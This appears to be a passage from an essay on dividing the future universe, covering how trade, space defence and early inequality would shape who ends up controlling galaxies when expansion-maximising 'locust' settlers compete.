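Trade also works only if the other party wants something besides more power. In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why trade would fail with "locusts", the settlers Forethought fears, who want only to acquire and consume. Someone who wants paperclips and someone who wants happy people both want resources to use later, so both would rather not waste them in a race. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, or about a million years sooner on a journey of 100 million years, and nobody could offer it anything that would make it slow down.

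Carlsmith gives several reasons why people with good values might fail to compete, even without locusts. Many people assume they could copy whatever strategy works and use the proceeds differently at the end, but they may refuse to lie or exploit others. They may also have to protect fragile human bodies, spend resources on making sure their descendants keep their values, or stop to think while someone else rushes ahead. Each of these could be a small disadvantage that grows over time, so an equal division at the start might not stay equal.

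A commenter on the talk replied that the first owner of a galaxy could probably defend it with few resources. He put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, and concluded that leaving the locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a physical argument that defence is easier. An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives, so it must carry its braking fuel all the way. If the ships have to slow down by five times their exhaust speed, each tonne that arrives requires about 148 tonnes of ship and fuel at the start of braking (e⁵, ignoring relativity).

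This is a good reason to think conquest would take a lot of resources, but missiles don't have to slow down. An attacker who couldn't capture a galaxy might still wreck it, or threaten to. Defence protects only galaxies that somebody has already reached. If most of the universe is unclaimed, or if owners have titles to galaxies but no one there to defend them, the fastest settlers could still take nearly everything. The commenter's 20% is therefore more convincing for a universe that people have already settled than for one they are about to divide. He also accepted that vacuum collapse or a race to launch probes could do comparable damage.

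Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence will be easier. He thinks the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. But the power needed to enforce such limits also frightens him, because it could lead to tyranny or stop people from learning and changing. He also thinks a universe of locusts might not be entirely worthless. They would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and perhaps anything that intelligent is conscious.

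### When the first split stops mattering

If defence is easy and someone prevents the worst threats, trade could make up for a surprising amount of inequality. People would use the galaxies in much the same way whether everyone had equal shares or the richest tenth owned 90% of everything, as long as rich and poor had the same mixture of aims. In the unequal case, a poor utilitarian would control only 1/81 as much as a rich one, but the rich utilitarians would use their resources as the poor ones wanted. This would be little help to someone who mainly wants a long life for themselves, because a richer person with the same wish would be trying to extend their own life.

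Shares weighted by power would probably have a larger effect than this, because powerful people are unlikely to have the same aims as everyone else. If struggles for control favour the ruthless, they will have more to spend in every later auction. And if ten people own everything, including the nearby stars, the rest of humanity will have nothing to trade with them, not even labour, because AIs will do all the work.

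Large owners may also choose not to trade. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes an argument that an actor who starts with more than half of all resources and refuses to trade will get a growing share of the world's output. This could happen if larger economies grow faster, for instance because they make more discoveries. If growth rates are proportional to size, an economy of 60 units will double to 120 while a rival's grows from 40 to 60, so its share rises from 60% to 67%. A majority could also make a minority's share useless by banning what the minority wants to do with it.

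The timing of trade also matters. Many people today would happily exchange distant galaxies for a comfortable life, so those who want the galaxies could buy them cheaply and a lopsided first division might not last. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once everyone is very rich, people may want more of everything without limit and be much harder to satisfy. A waiting period on sales could therefore leave far more of the universe with whoever received it first.
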